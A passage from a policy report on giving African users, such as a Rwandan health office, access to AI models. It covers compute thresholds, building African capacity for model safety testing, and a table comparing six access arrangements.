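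A well-chosen threshold would have little effect on the Rwandan office at present. The models most likely to exceed it are too large for the office to run, and the office could still use them through an API, though it could no longer switch between hosts. The threshold would do more harm if small models also became good enough to cross it, because health workers without a signal have no other way to use AI. The people who set the threshold should therefore estimate what offline users would lose as well as what attackers would gain.

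### Safety work by African countries

Whichever arrangement African governments choose, they would need people who can test models. According to the Brookings essay, open access may not be enough to give African researchers a real part in this work. Developers still decide what to share, and one African researcher told the essay's author that requests for access met with scepticism. Computing is also scarce. Even among data scientists who pay for cloud processors, most can afford no more than $1,000 a month, which the essay equates to about two hours a day on an old Nvidia A100. That implies a price of nearly $17 an hour, which looks far too high. At the $4 an hour assumed earlier for a newer chip, $1,000 would buy about eight hours a day.

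Testing a hosted model requires no graphics processor, and the main expense is paying fluent speakers to judge the answers. This supports the essay's best suggestion, that African researchers specialise in testing models in African languages and offer developers that expertise in return for access. The *AfriGuard* benchmark and Kenya's part in the joint government tests show that such work has begun.

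Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* proposes that the Africa AI Council set up a permanent regional task force. The task force could test each model once for many countries, publish the results by language and handle complaints about wrongful bans. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) lists dangers the task force could look for, including election disinformation, surveillance, and failures of models trained mostly on Western data. The task force should be independent of any government service it tests.

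### The six arrangements compared

The table assumes that each arrangement works as intended. "Offline" means without any connection at the user's location.

| Arrangement | Offline use | Cost to the user | Who can withdraw access | Can users remove safeguards? | Is misuse visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised API | No | Little or nothing until the subsidy ends | Developer, its government or the donor | No | Yes, to the developer |
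| National or regional service | No | Low if subsidised | Operator or its government | Not on the service, but they can download the same model | Only on the service |
| Closed model on servers in the country | No, except at the server's site | High for the institution, low for its users | Developer, its government or the server's owner | Very hard if the hardware protection holds | To the server's owner, but usually not the developer |
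| Verified downloads | Yes, with suitable hardware | Hardware and staff | In practice nobody, once the user has a copy | Yes | Rarely, unless someone audits the user |
| Small open models, large closed ones | Small models only | A good enough phone or laptop, plus any API fees | Nobody for small models, the developer for large ones | Small models only | Large models only |
| Local model, guard and hosted backup | Yes, for easier questions | A good enough phone, plus small API fees | Nobody for the local model, the provider for the backup | Yes, on a phone they control | Hosted questions, and local ones if the app uploads them |
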